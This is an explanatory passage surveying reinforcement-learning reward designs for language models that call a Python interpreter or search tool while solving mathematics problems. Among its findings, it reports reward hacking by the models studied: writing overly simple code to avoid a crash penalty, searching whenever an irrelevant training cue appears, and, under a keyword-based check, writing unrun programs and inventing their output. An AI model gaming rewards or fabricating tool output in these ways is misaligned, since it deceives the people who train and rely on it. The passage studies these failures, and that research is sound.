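Consistent tags and working code together added 17.5 points on AIME24 without any reinforcement learning. The stages build on one another, so a different order might have changed how many points each one added. In the fourth row, replacing the rewriting model's guesses at interpreter output with the real output, and dropping or converting solutions that no longer made sense, added about 3.5 points on each contest. This result is relevant to ReTool's examples, where some of the interpreter outputs may also be guesses.

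When cleaning the data, Luo and colleagues also removed examples with programs of five lines or fewer. They had found that most of these programs did easy calculations, and they didn't want the model to learn to call the interpreter for those.

### Half a point off for code that crashes

ToRL includes an optional penalty meant to improve the model's code during reinforcement learning, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward of any response containing code that fails to run. A correct response with failed code earns 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −1.5 instead of −1. Li and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model and saw no gain in accuracy. They suspect that the model wrote overly simple programs to avoid errors, which made it worse at solving problems.

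A short calculation shows how this could happen. If q is the chance of a correct answer and f the chance that the response contains failed code, the expected reward is

*2q − 1 − 0.5f*

A four-percentage-point rise in the crash rate cancels the reward from a one-point rise in accuracy. Suppose a complex program leads to the right answer 50% of the time and crashes 30% of the time, while a simple one leads to the right answer 45% of the time and crashes 5% of the time. The expected rewards are −0.15 and −0.125, so training would favor the simple program even though it solves fewer problems. Prose cannot crash, so the penalty also discourages calling the interpreter.

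The distortion is greatest on problems the model cannot yet solve. If all eight responses are wrong and three contain failed code, those three get an advantage of −1.29 and the other five get +0.77. The model learns to give wrong answers without failed code. With the plain outcome reward, it would have learned nothing from this group. The selection rule in rStar2-Agent avoids this distortion because it favors clean code only among correct responses.

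Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and the accuracy curves cannot confirm it. In the default ToRL runs, which rewarded only the answer, the share of programs that ran without errors was already rising, so the penalty may have had little room to improve the code further.

### A penalty that cancels out

In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe software for training models with many kinds of tools, including a Python interpreter, web search and image operations. Their mathematics reward has two parts. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second, which they call a tool reward, is 0 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. They write that this design encourages the model to explore using Python.

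As printed, the reward cannot do this, because neither part depends on whether the response called the interpreter. Every correct response earns 1 and every wrong one earns −1.25. GRPO then removes any effect of the penalty's larger size, as it does whenever all right answers earn one value and all wrong answers another.

The formula may be missing a condition, such as one that applies the penalty only to wrong answers reached without a call. That rule would encourage calls on problems the model fails to solve, without lowering the reward for a correct solution in prose. It matches the description better than the printed formula does, but this is a guess about what Jiang and colleagues intended.

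Their results don't show an effect of the extra term either. Their models, trained from the same base model as ToRL-7B, averaged 61.7% with GRPO and 62.2% with DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for ToRL-7B in their table. ToRL-7B was trained with only the plain reward, but also on different problems.

For two other tools, Jiang and colleagues used rewards that do depend on calls. In web search, a response earns an extra 0.1 if it calls the search tool, whether or not its answer is right. For questions about images, they adopted a bonus that fades as calls become common:

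*bonus = 0.5 × max(0.3 − share of responses with a call, 0)*

Only responses that use the tool receive the bonus. It is 0.10 if one response in ten calls the tool, and zero once three in ten do. A separate deduction of 0.05 for each call after the first discourages long series of calls.

This bonus is strongest when calls are rare, which is when an outcome reward is weakest. It raises the call rate until many groups contain responses both with and without calls. After that, the outcome reward determines whether the model learns to call the tool. Jiang and colleagues report that without this reward design, the number of image operations fell to zero within a few training steps. On V\* Bench, a test of finding details in images, the model scored 78.8% when trained for accuracy alone and 82.7% when trained with the extra terms.

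### A bonus that grows with the number of calls

In AgentMath, the bonus for tool use keeps growing. If a correct response makes N calls, with N above zero, Luo and colleagues add

*min(1, 0.1 + 0.01N)*

to its reward of 1. Wrong responses earn 0 however many calls they make. A correct answer is thus worth 1 in prose, 1.16 with six calls and 1.40 with thirty. The bonus stops growing at 90 calls, where it doubles the reward. Since the largest call budget in their training was 96, this limit hardly restrains the model. They describe the term as rewarding efficient tool use, but between two correct solutions it always favors the one with more calls until both reach the limit.

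To test the bonus, they took the model trained on the 20,000 cleaned examples and ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Reward in training | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5 | 53.3 | 56.9 | 5.4 |
| Correct answer only | 65.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 5.7 |
| Bonus on all answers, 0.1 + 0.01N | 66.4 | 56.3 | 61.4 | 6.2 |
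| Bonus on correct answers, 0.1 + 0.01N | 67.4 | 57.7 | 62.6 | 6.3 |
| Bonus on correct answers, 0.1 + 0.02N | 66.7 | 56.8 | 61.8 | 6.6 |
| Bonus on correct answers, 0.2 + 0.01N | 66.9 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 6.1 |

All four bonuses beat the plain reward, which is some evidence that modestly encouraging tool use helped. The best gained 2.4 points, or about one and a half problems out of the 60. Luo and colleagues chose its settings by comparing scores on these same problems, so its lead probably overstates the benefit. More calls did not reliably lead to more correct answers, since the run with the most calls had only the second-highest score among the three bonuses for correct answers.

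There is a good theoretical reason to limit the bonus to correct answers, even though the measured advantage is small. With a plain outcome reward, calls become more common when q_c, the success rate with code, is above q_t, the success rate in text. With a bonus b on every answer, the condition weakens to q_c + b > q_t. With a bonus only on correct answers, it becomes q_c(1 + b) > q_t. For six calls, b is 0.16, and training encourages calls whenever success with code is above these values:

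| Success in text | Plain reward | Bonus on correct answers | Bonus on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 60.3% | 54% |
| 40% | 40% | 34.5% | 24% |
| 10% | 10% | 8.6% | any value |

On a hard problem, giving the bonus to all answers would encourage calls that never lead to a correct answer. Giving it only to correct answers can still encourage calls that do some harm, but the lower the success rate, the smaller that harm has to be.

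The full training run used the bonus on correct answers and started from a model trained on 316,000 examples. AIME24 accuracy rose from 78.4% to 89.8%, the average number of calls from 27 to 31, and the share of responses using code from about 70% to 95%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reward effectively guides the model's decisions about calling. But these runs have no control without the bonus, and code use rose similarly in ToRL and ReTool with a plain reward.

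Luo and colleagues' comparison with ReTool also cannot show how much of their model's lead came from the bonus. They used the same base model and number of examples, with 400 steps of reinforcement learning, and say that only the way of rewriting the examples differed. Their model led on AIME24 by 3.2 points before reinforcement learning and by 7.8 points afterwards. They credit the larger lead to their reinforcement learning strategy, which contradicts their claim that only the examples differed.

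### A bonus for calling early

Lin and Xu wanted to change when the model calls the interpreter, not how often. They noticed that models often do most of their reasoning in prose and use the interpreter only for a final calculation or check. They thought earlier calls might lead the model to explore a problem with code and find strategies it would otherwise miss.

Their first attempt added a bonus to the reward of each correct response that contained code. If pᵢ is the position of the first program in response i, counted in tokens, the reward is

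*Rᵢ = 1 + δ × clip((pᵢ − mean of p) ÷ standard deviation of p, −c, c)*

The coefficient δ is negative, so a response earns slightly more than 1 if it calls the tool earlier than the others and slightly less if it calls later. The clip function keeps this adjustment between −c and c, so one very early or very late call cannot dominate.

The bonus looks harmless, since a late correct answer still earns far more than a wrong one. But training soon became unstable and the training reward collapsed. The reason lies in groups where every answer is correct. The table compares three groups of four responses:

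| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, no bonus | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All correct, with bonus | 1.05, 1.02, 0.98, 0.95 | +1.31, +0.53, −0.53, −1.31 |
| One wrong, with bonus | 1.05, 1.02, 0.98, 0 | +0.65, +0.58, +0.49, −1.73 |

In the second group, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.038. Subtracting the mean removes the credit for being correct, and dividing by 0.038 multiplies the remaining differences by about 26. Two correct responses get negative advantages only because they called the interpreter later than the other two. Training then makes every token in those two responses less likely, including sound reasoning and working code.

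A smaller bonus would not help. Rewards of 1.005, 1.002, 0.998 and 0.995 give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the differences between the rewards. In the third group, the wrong answer keeps the standard deviation large, so training encourages all three correct responses and their timing has only a small effect.

The problem can also grow during training, because a model gets more groups entirely right as it improves. DAPO, which Lin and Xu used, normally discards such groups. But the bonus makes their rewards unequal, so a filter that looks for equal rewards would no longer recognize them. That may be how these groups got into the update, though the paper does not describe how the filter treated them.

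This also suggests why AgentMath's bonus did not cause a collapse. Luo and colleagues discarded groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, so the bonus could not become the only signal. It could still penalize a correct answer. If six of eight responses are correct with 30 calls each, one is correct in prose and one is wrong, the rewards are 1.4, 1 and 0, and their mean is 1.175. The correct prose solution gets an advantage of about −0.38, so the model would learn to avoid it because it didn't use the tool.

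### Adding the preference after normalization

Lin and Xu's solution, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. The algorithm first computes the ordinary advantage from correctness, A_correct. It then adjusts the advantage of each correct response with code:

*Aᵢ = A_correct,ᵢ + clip(δ × (pᵢ − mean of p) ÷ mean of L, −k × A_correct,ᵢ, k × A_correct,ᵢ)*

L is the length of a response, and both averages include only the group's correct responses that contain code. The constant k is below 1, so the adjustment can never exceed the reward for a correct answer. Lin and Xu tried a conservative version, with δ = −2 and k = 0.7, and an aggressive one, with δ = −2.5 and k = 0.9.

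Suppose six of eight responses are correct, which gives each correct response an ordinary advantage of +0.58. Four of the six contain code, and those four average 10,000 tokens in length. The conservative settings limit the adjustment to 0.7 × 0.58, or about 0.40, in either direction.

| First call at token | Adjustment before the limit | Adjustment after the limit | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
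| 1,000 | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.98 |
| 3,500 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.68 |
| 4,500 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.48 |
| 7,000 | −0.60 | −0.40 | +0.17 |

Every correct response keeps a positive advantage. If all eight responses are correct, as in the group that wrecked training under the first method, A_correct is zero, so both limits are zero, the adjustment disappears and the group has no effect.

Dividing by the average length also avoids magnifying trivial differences in when responses make their first calls. Suppose three responses make theirs at tokens 3,990, 4,000 and 4,010. Dividing each position's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, while dividing it by an average length of 10,000 tokens gives −0.001, 0 and +0.001.

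### What changed and what did not

Both versions of ASPO trained as smoothly as the baseline, which used the interpreter but had no preference for early calls. On AIME25, where Lin and Xu averaged 16 responses per problem, the average position of the first call moved from token 4,000 to token 1,000. The average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and nearly all responses now contained code. Both versions' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's.

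The change was even larger on the last problem of AIME25. Four of the baseline's 16 responses contained no interpreter calls, and the median was two. With ASPO, all 16 contained at least one call, the median was 13, and a quarter contained more than 20.

The formula does not directly reward extra calls. It also does not favor code over prose on average, because the adjustments for early and late calls roughly cancel, and a correct response in prose still receives the full +0.58. The rise in calls is probably a side effect. As the model becomes more likely to open a code block near the beginning, fewer responses contain no code, and those that start early have more room for further calls.

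Lin and Xu read many of the responses and found no trivial programs inserted just to satisfy the incentive. They also cite the stable accuracy as evidence against reward hacking. The stable accuracy shows that the early calls did no serious damage, but it also suggests that the additional calls did little to solve problems. A program can be relevant to the problem and still compute something the model would have worked out correctly anyway.

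The test could have missed a small benefit. With 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, chance variation between attempts alone can produce a standard error of up to about 3 points in the difference between two models, so a real gain or loss of 2 points would be hard to detect. But the hope was that early calls would lead to new ways of solving problems, and a large effect of that kind should have been visible.

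The baseline's behavior also suggests that calling earlier does not improve accuracy. If calling at token 1,000 led to correct answers more often than calling at token 4,000, a plain outcome reward would favor early calls whenever a group contained both, yet the baseline still called late. Early calls may have been too rare for the reward to reinforce them, but ASPO made them common and accuracy still did not rise.

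Frequent calls may still be useful. In the ASTER experiments, models that had learned from examples with at least nine calls reached higher accuracy than those that had learned from examples with fewer. The examples with more calls also showed how to build on one result in the next program. ASPO changes when the model calls the tool without showing it what to do with the calls, so the model may have started its usual calculations sooner instead of learning to explore.

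One way to find out would be to remove the adjustment once early calls are common and continue training with the outcome reward alone. If the first call moved back towards token 4,000, early calls would probably be doing some harm. If it stayed near token 1,000, the result would be harder to interpret, because an outcome reward does not penalize useless calls and training is slow to remove a behavior that affects nearly every response.

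## 2026: calls that the problem does not need

The extra calls that ASPO produced did not change accuracy, so the model probably did not need most of them. In 2026 several groups measured how often models make unneeded calls and looked inside the models for information about whether a call is needed. Others changed the reward to discourage calls that do not help.

### When a call is necessary

A call is necessary if the model is less likely to reach the right answer without it. This depends on the model as well as the problem, since a small model may need an interpreter for a multiplication that a larger one can do in text.

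An outcome reward cannot penalize a harmless call, because only the success rates with code (q_c) and in text (q_t) matter to it. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write down when a call is worth making if calls have a cost:

*q_c − q_t > λ × (extra cost of the call) ÷ R*

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the reward's weight on cost. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so any gain justifies a call.

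### Calls on easy questions

Zeng and colleagues had each model answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions eight times in text. They counted a question as easy for a model that got it right at least half the time, and as hard otherwise. They then gave each model a Python interpreter and let it choose whether to use it. The table shows the four models in the study that had learned to use code by reinforcement learning.

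| Model | Easy: text → with Python | Easy: calls | Hard: text → with Python | Hard: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 → 96.9 | 1.20 | 19.3 → 52.7 | 1.83 |
| ZeroTIR-7B | 92.6 → 83.8 | 0.21 | 18.1 → 23.4 | 0.29 |
| ReTool-7B | 92.3 → 87.2 | 1.19 | 23.0 → 28.0 | 1.25 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 → 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 → 12.2 | 2.90 |

Only SimpleTIR called the tool much more often on hard questions. ReTool-32B made about three calls per grade-school question, whether or not it could answer in text.

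The changes in accuracy are less reliable. The text scores appear to come from the same eight attempts used to decide which questions were easy, so luck inflates them for easy questions and lowers them for hard ones. A fresh set of text attempts would also have scored lower on the easy questions and higher on the hard ones.

The study's figures for commercial models also look doubtful. They show Claude Haiku 4.5 failing 959 of the 1,319 questions in most attempts, compared with 227 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A fault in the scoring or in access to the model seems more likely than a real difference in ability.

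Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 text answers for each problem from GSM8K and AIME to measure ability in text more finely. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time in text, and often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. In their GSM8K test, the same model averaged only 0.56 calls per easy question, so the settings must have differed, but in neither test did the calls go mainly to the problems where text failed.

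### What a small charge per call reveals

Zeng and colleagues also followed the ReTool recipe, rewarding only correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the 7B model's calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per response. They argue that this is excessive because, before reinforcement learning, none of the model's correct answers used that many calls. But the trained model may solve harder problems, which could require more calls.

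In a second, more convincing experiment, they continued training with the reward for each correct answer reduced by 0.05 per call, up to 16 calls. Since a wrong answer earned −1, a single call now had to raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to above 82.1% to increase the expected reward. Averaged over GSM8K and the two AIME sets, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model's individual results give a drop from 2.6 calls to 1.1 and a rise in accuracy of 0.6 points.

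The model therefore didn't need most of the calls, at least once it had practised working without them. However, the extra training may have hidden some of the drop in accuracy from making fewer calls, and the 7B model still solved about one fewer of the 30 problems on AIME24.

### Information about need inside the model

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that something in the network does distinguish problems that need a tool from those that do not, so the lack of such a signal may not explain why models call tools indiscriminately. Neither study tested models trained for mathematics with code.

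Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model tried every problem ten times without a tool, and a problem was labeled as needing one if the model failed even once. The models then answered the problems with a calculator available. The call rates below are calculated from the published counts. A mismatch is either a call on a problem that did not need one or no call on a problem that did.

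| Model | Call rate, tool needed | Call rate, tool not needed | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often, and the other three models mostly called it too rarely. The smallest model called it more often on problems that it could reliably solve without it. However, the label is strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

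As a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Cheng and colleagues trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on these numbers, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and one to predict whether it would call it. Both probes worked fairly well on arithmetic. But just before the model wrote its first token, they relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden states, so the information about need had little connection with the decision to call.

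They then used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one when it did not. Mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the probe determines every call in this setup, the mismatch rate is the probe's error rate. The result therefore confirms that the model's internal states contain information about need, but it doesn't show that the answers improved.

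In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool for a given task. The tasks included calculations, factual questions and procedures such as tracing a program, each at three levels of difficulty. They labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, then trained the probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time across six models. It also worked within each level of difficulty, so it was not just detecting the level.

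Depending on the probe's output, the software started the model's reply at test time with a short sentence stating either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. On hard tasks, the probe lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and calls by 0.24 per task, whereas telling the models that tools were expensive lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and calls by 0.35 per task. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) likewise reports that estimates from hidden states usually led to better decisions than the models' own judgments of whether they needed a tool.

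A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to use that information when deciding whether to call the tool, but a reward based only on the answer provides little training signal for this when unnecessary calls don't make the answer wrong.

### An irrelevant tag that triggers searches

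The same gap in the reward lets a model learn the wrong reason for calling a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection. The model could search the web or run Python. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems, but not both.

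Three cues accompanied the factual questions: a tag resembling an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affects whether a question needs a search. But during training, a model that searches whenever a cue appears earns the same reward as one that searches because the question asks for a fact.

After 30 training steps, Yang and colleagues gave the model mathematics problems that did not need a search, once with the cue and once without it. The problems were the same both times, so any difference in the search rate must come from the cue.

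| Cue | Test set | Search rate, without → with cue | Accuracy, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 0.9 → 40.1 | 84.4 → 83.0 |
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 2.7 → 22.6 | 54.0 → 53.4 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2 → 21.3 | 89.2 → 86.4 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8 → 9.5 | 57.8 → 56.4 |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 0.0 → 9.5 | 93.4 → 81.6 |
| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 1.7 → 23.4 | 57.4 → 48.8 |

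Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in models trained without one, so the association came from training.

The web-index tag raised searches on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a test that records only the final answer would barely reveal the extra searches. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy much more, but searches can't fully explain the drop. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 11.8 points although fewer than 10% of responses included a search, and on DeepMath the instruction also lowered accuracy by about 5 points in a model trained without cues.

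Yang and colleagues then weakened the link between the answer-tag instruction and factual questions. On DeepMath, the cue raised searches by 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual, 12.1 points when 90% were, and 11.7 points when 80% were. At 70% the effect disappeared, and at 60% and 50% it was no more than about 2 points. This threshold of roughly 80% comes from one cue and one training run per setting, so it may not hold elsewhere.

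### Whether cues can trigger code

In other runs, the mathematics problems came with cues that suggested code, such as the header of a notebook cell or the first line of a Python script. These cues had little effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. The script line produced the largest increase, 5.2 points, but adding it to the prompts of a model trained without cues raised the rate by nearly as much.

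Even so, code calls may not be immune. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The model had barely learned to benefit from Python, so it had little successful Python use to associate with a cue.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the cues. Adding code cues to factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so a cue seems to work better when its meaning fits the tool. They conclude that a model forms these associations only for a tool it has learned to use well. But they compared just two tasks, which also differ in tool and question type. Training longer, until the model improves at mathematics with Python, would be a better test. ToRL and ReTool reached that stage, but neither tested for cues.

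### OTC: a smaller reward for each extra call

While some developers were adding bonuses for tool use, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, did the opposite. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), rewards a correct answer most when it uses the fewest calls. In the version for PPO, the reward for a correct answer is scaled by

*cos(mπ ÷ (2m + c))*

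where m is the number of calls and c controls how fast the reward falls. With c = 4, for example, a correct answer keeps its full value with no calls, 87% with one, 71% with two and 50% with four.

Reducing the reward for tool calls is most dangerous on problems where code helps a lot but the model sometimes succeeds without it. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time in text and 75% of the time with four calls, and using four calls halves the reward for a correct answer. The expected rewards are 0.40 for text and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for code, so training favors text even though it is 35 percentage points less accurate. If the model never succeeds in text, using code still has the higher expected reward, however many calls it makes.

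The version for GRPO compares the number of calls in each response with the fewest in any correct response to the same problem. Wang and colleagues treat this minimum as an estimate of the optimal number, but one lucky guess without code sets it to zero, even if code is far more reliable. *CARE-PO* (2026) adds that the minimum drifts as the model changes, so training has no fixed standard for how many calls a problem needs.

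Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer calls, across search and code, with comparable accuracy. They also report up to 215.4% higher "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This measure can favor a model that gets fewer answers right if it also makes far fewer calls. For example, 50 correct answers from 100 calls give a productivity of 0.5, while 40 correct answers from 40 calls give a productivity of 1.

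### AdaTIR: a penalty that depends on difficulty

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, object that a penalty strong enough to remove needless calls on easy problems will also discourage useful ones on hard problems. They penalize a correct response with N calls by

*λ × sin(π/2 × N ÷ N_max)*

but only if more than 20% of the responses in its group are correct. The call budget N_max is 4. The name suggests a finer distinction than this makes, since a problem that the model solves in 4 of 16 attempts already counts as easy.

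Adding the penalty to the reward would cause the problem that Lin and Xu met with their bonus for early calls in groups where every answer is correct. Fang and Sun therefore compute separate advantages for correctness and for the penalty, then limit the influence of the penalty. For a correct response,

*A = A_correct + 0.9 × clip(A_penalty, −0.99 × |A_correct| − η, 0.99 × |A_correct| + η)*

where η is a small constant. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unlimited penalty cut calls on AIME25 from 0.97 to 0.27 and accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0%. Training collapsed near step 1,100. With the limit, the model made 0.70 calls and accuracy stayed at 26.7%.

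The published formula can still discourage a necessary call. Suppose all 16 responses make one call and 12 are correct. Each correct response has an A_correct of +0.58. Because wrong responses carry no penalty, A_penalty for the correct ones is −0.58, and their final advantage is about +0.06. The four wrong responses keep an advantage of −1.73. The advantages sum to about −6 across the group, so the update makes calling less likely, although none of the responses shows whether the model could solve the problem without the tool.

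### EAPO: responses that may not use the tool

*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides that missing test. In its method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), the model must produce at least two of the 16 responses to each problem without tools. For these responses, the prompt forbids tool calls, and the software blocks any that the model attempts.

The reward R for a response with c calls then becomes

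*R × [d + (1 − d) × e^(−(c − c_min))]*

where d is the share of wrong responses in the group and c_min is the fewest calls in any correct response. If 12 of 16 responses are correct and one of them used no tool, a correct response with one call earns 0.53. If only 4 are correct, again with one in text, it earns 0.84. If no response succeeds without a call, c_min is 1 and a single call costs nothing. EAPO therefore avoids the problem in the AdaTIR example.

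Two text responses are still a small sample. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time in text has a 51% chance of getting at least one of two right, in which case the formula treats every call as avoidable.

With EAPO, the 7B model averaged 0.99 code calls on five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as the 0.96 under ordinary GRPO. The reduction in tool calls came mostly from search questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On GSM8K the model still made about one call per question, although the original model answered 90.2% of those questions in text.

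This is surprising because the formula should strongly favor text answers on such questions. If all 16 responses are correct and two of them use no tools, those two get an advantage of +2.65, while those with one call get −0.38. The model may have learned to answer without tools only when the prompt forbids them, which the test prompts never do.

### A language model as the judge of need

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the cue-driven searches by judging each call separately. GPT-5 Nano received the question, the type of tool and the model's input to it, and decided whether the call was necessary. The reward was

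*1 or 0 for the answer − 0.5 × (number of calls judged unnecessary)*

With this reward, the search rate on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue. Accuracy on GSM8K with the web-index tag was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the judge. But Yang and colleagues report accuracy under this reward only for mathematics, so it is unclear whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

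The penalty can also outweigh the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer with three calls judged unnecessary earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer with no calls. If the judge mistakenly labels a useful call unnecessary, training discourages that call unless it raises the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

Such mistakes seem likely with code. The judge is instructed to count a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer without it, which excludes calls for trivial arithmetic and double-checking. But a small model may need Python for arithmetic that is trivial for a competent one, and checking a solution with a program sometimes leads to a correction, as in the ToRL example with the twelve balls. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the model called Python under this reward.

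### Savings on easy and hard problems

The table compares the remedies that researchers tested on code for mathematics. Each arrow points from the result for a model trained without the remedy to the result for one trained with it. The OTC figures come from Fang and Sun's comparison, except that OTC's AIME24 accuracy is calculated from the productivity they list.

| Remedy | GSM8K calls | GSM8K accuracy | AIME24 calls | AIME24 accuracy |
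|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 off per call, 7B | 2.2 → 0.3 | 92.3 → 92.4 | 4.5 → 2.3 | 40.0 → 35.8 |
| OTC, 1.5B | – | – | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3 → about 20 |
| AdaTIR, 7B | 0.83 → 0.02 | 91.0 → 92.8 | 2.02 → 1.45 | 33.8 → 37.1 |
| EAPO, 7B | 1.08 → 1.01 | 90.8 → 92.0 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 23.3 → 30.0 |

On GSM8K, two of the remedies removed most calls without visibly lowering accuracy, which is strong evidence that those calls were unnecessary. The AIME24 results are much less certain, since no change in accuracy exceeds two problems out of 30. Accuracy there also fell by about one problem with each of the two remedies that halved the calls. Removing a separate feature of EAPO, which gives some tokens more weight in training, lowered accuracy on MATH by 3.4 points, so EAPO's gain comes partly from that feature.

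AdaTIR may also have improved the model's reasoning in text. With every tool call blocked, the AdaTIR model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME24 than the ordinary GRPO model, though part of that lead could come from the GRPO model wasting output on blocked calls.

A model can make fewer calls without any penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* found that models that reasoned at length before acting made fewer calls than models that acted quickly. The models that reasoned longer were also more accurate overall, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. The two groups also differ in other ways, so making fewer calls may be a result of better reasoning rather than a cause of higher accuracy.

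The most direct way to test whether a call is necessary is to leave it out and see whether the same model can recover the information. *AdaVDR* (2026) does this for models that research questions about videos. Training that gave more weight to necessary steps raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2% on one benchmark and from 53.2% to 74.5% on another. For mathematics, developers could adapt the comparison that Cui and colleagues made for image tools. This would measure whether the model being trained needs each call, but it would require many extra responses per call.

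## 2026: which checking errors training exploits

In 2025 Huang and colleagues found that a check could accept more right answers than its predecessor and still ruin training, because it also accepted a single brace as an answer. Experiments in 2026 help explain why a check's error rate is a poor predictor of how much it harms training. Random errors mostly weaken the reward signal, but an error that the model can reproduce lets it earn rewards without solving the problem.

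### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, but it still favors right answers. In general it is

*J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate*

Training should favor right answers as long as J is above zero. When J is zero, the rewards don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and when it is below zero, wrong answers get higher rewards on average.

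In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, the model did not learn. So the improvement at 40% probably depended on the rewards still partly tracking correct answers, unlike other cases in which Qwen models gained from rewards that ignore the answer.

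Random errors can do more harm than this. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4. In another study in the review, which fixed the length of training and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### Errors that a model can reproduce

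*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checking errors on the same task. Two models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers in text, without an interpreter. The answers could be checked exactly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and still measure true accuracy. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems.

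| Error added to the check | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.1 |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

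Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3 switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were worse. With the 10% tolerance, the check accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, which left little to learn from. Accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, gave worse results than accepting both, especially for OLMo3, even though it let through fewer wrong answers.

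The two keywords had different effects because the models behaved differently when using them. "Certainly" usually came before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. When rewarded for "python", the models wrote a program that was never run and made up its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

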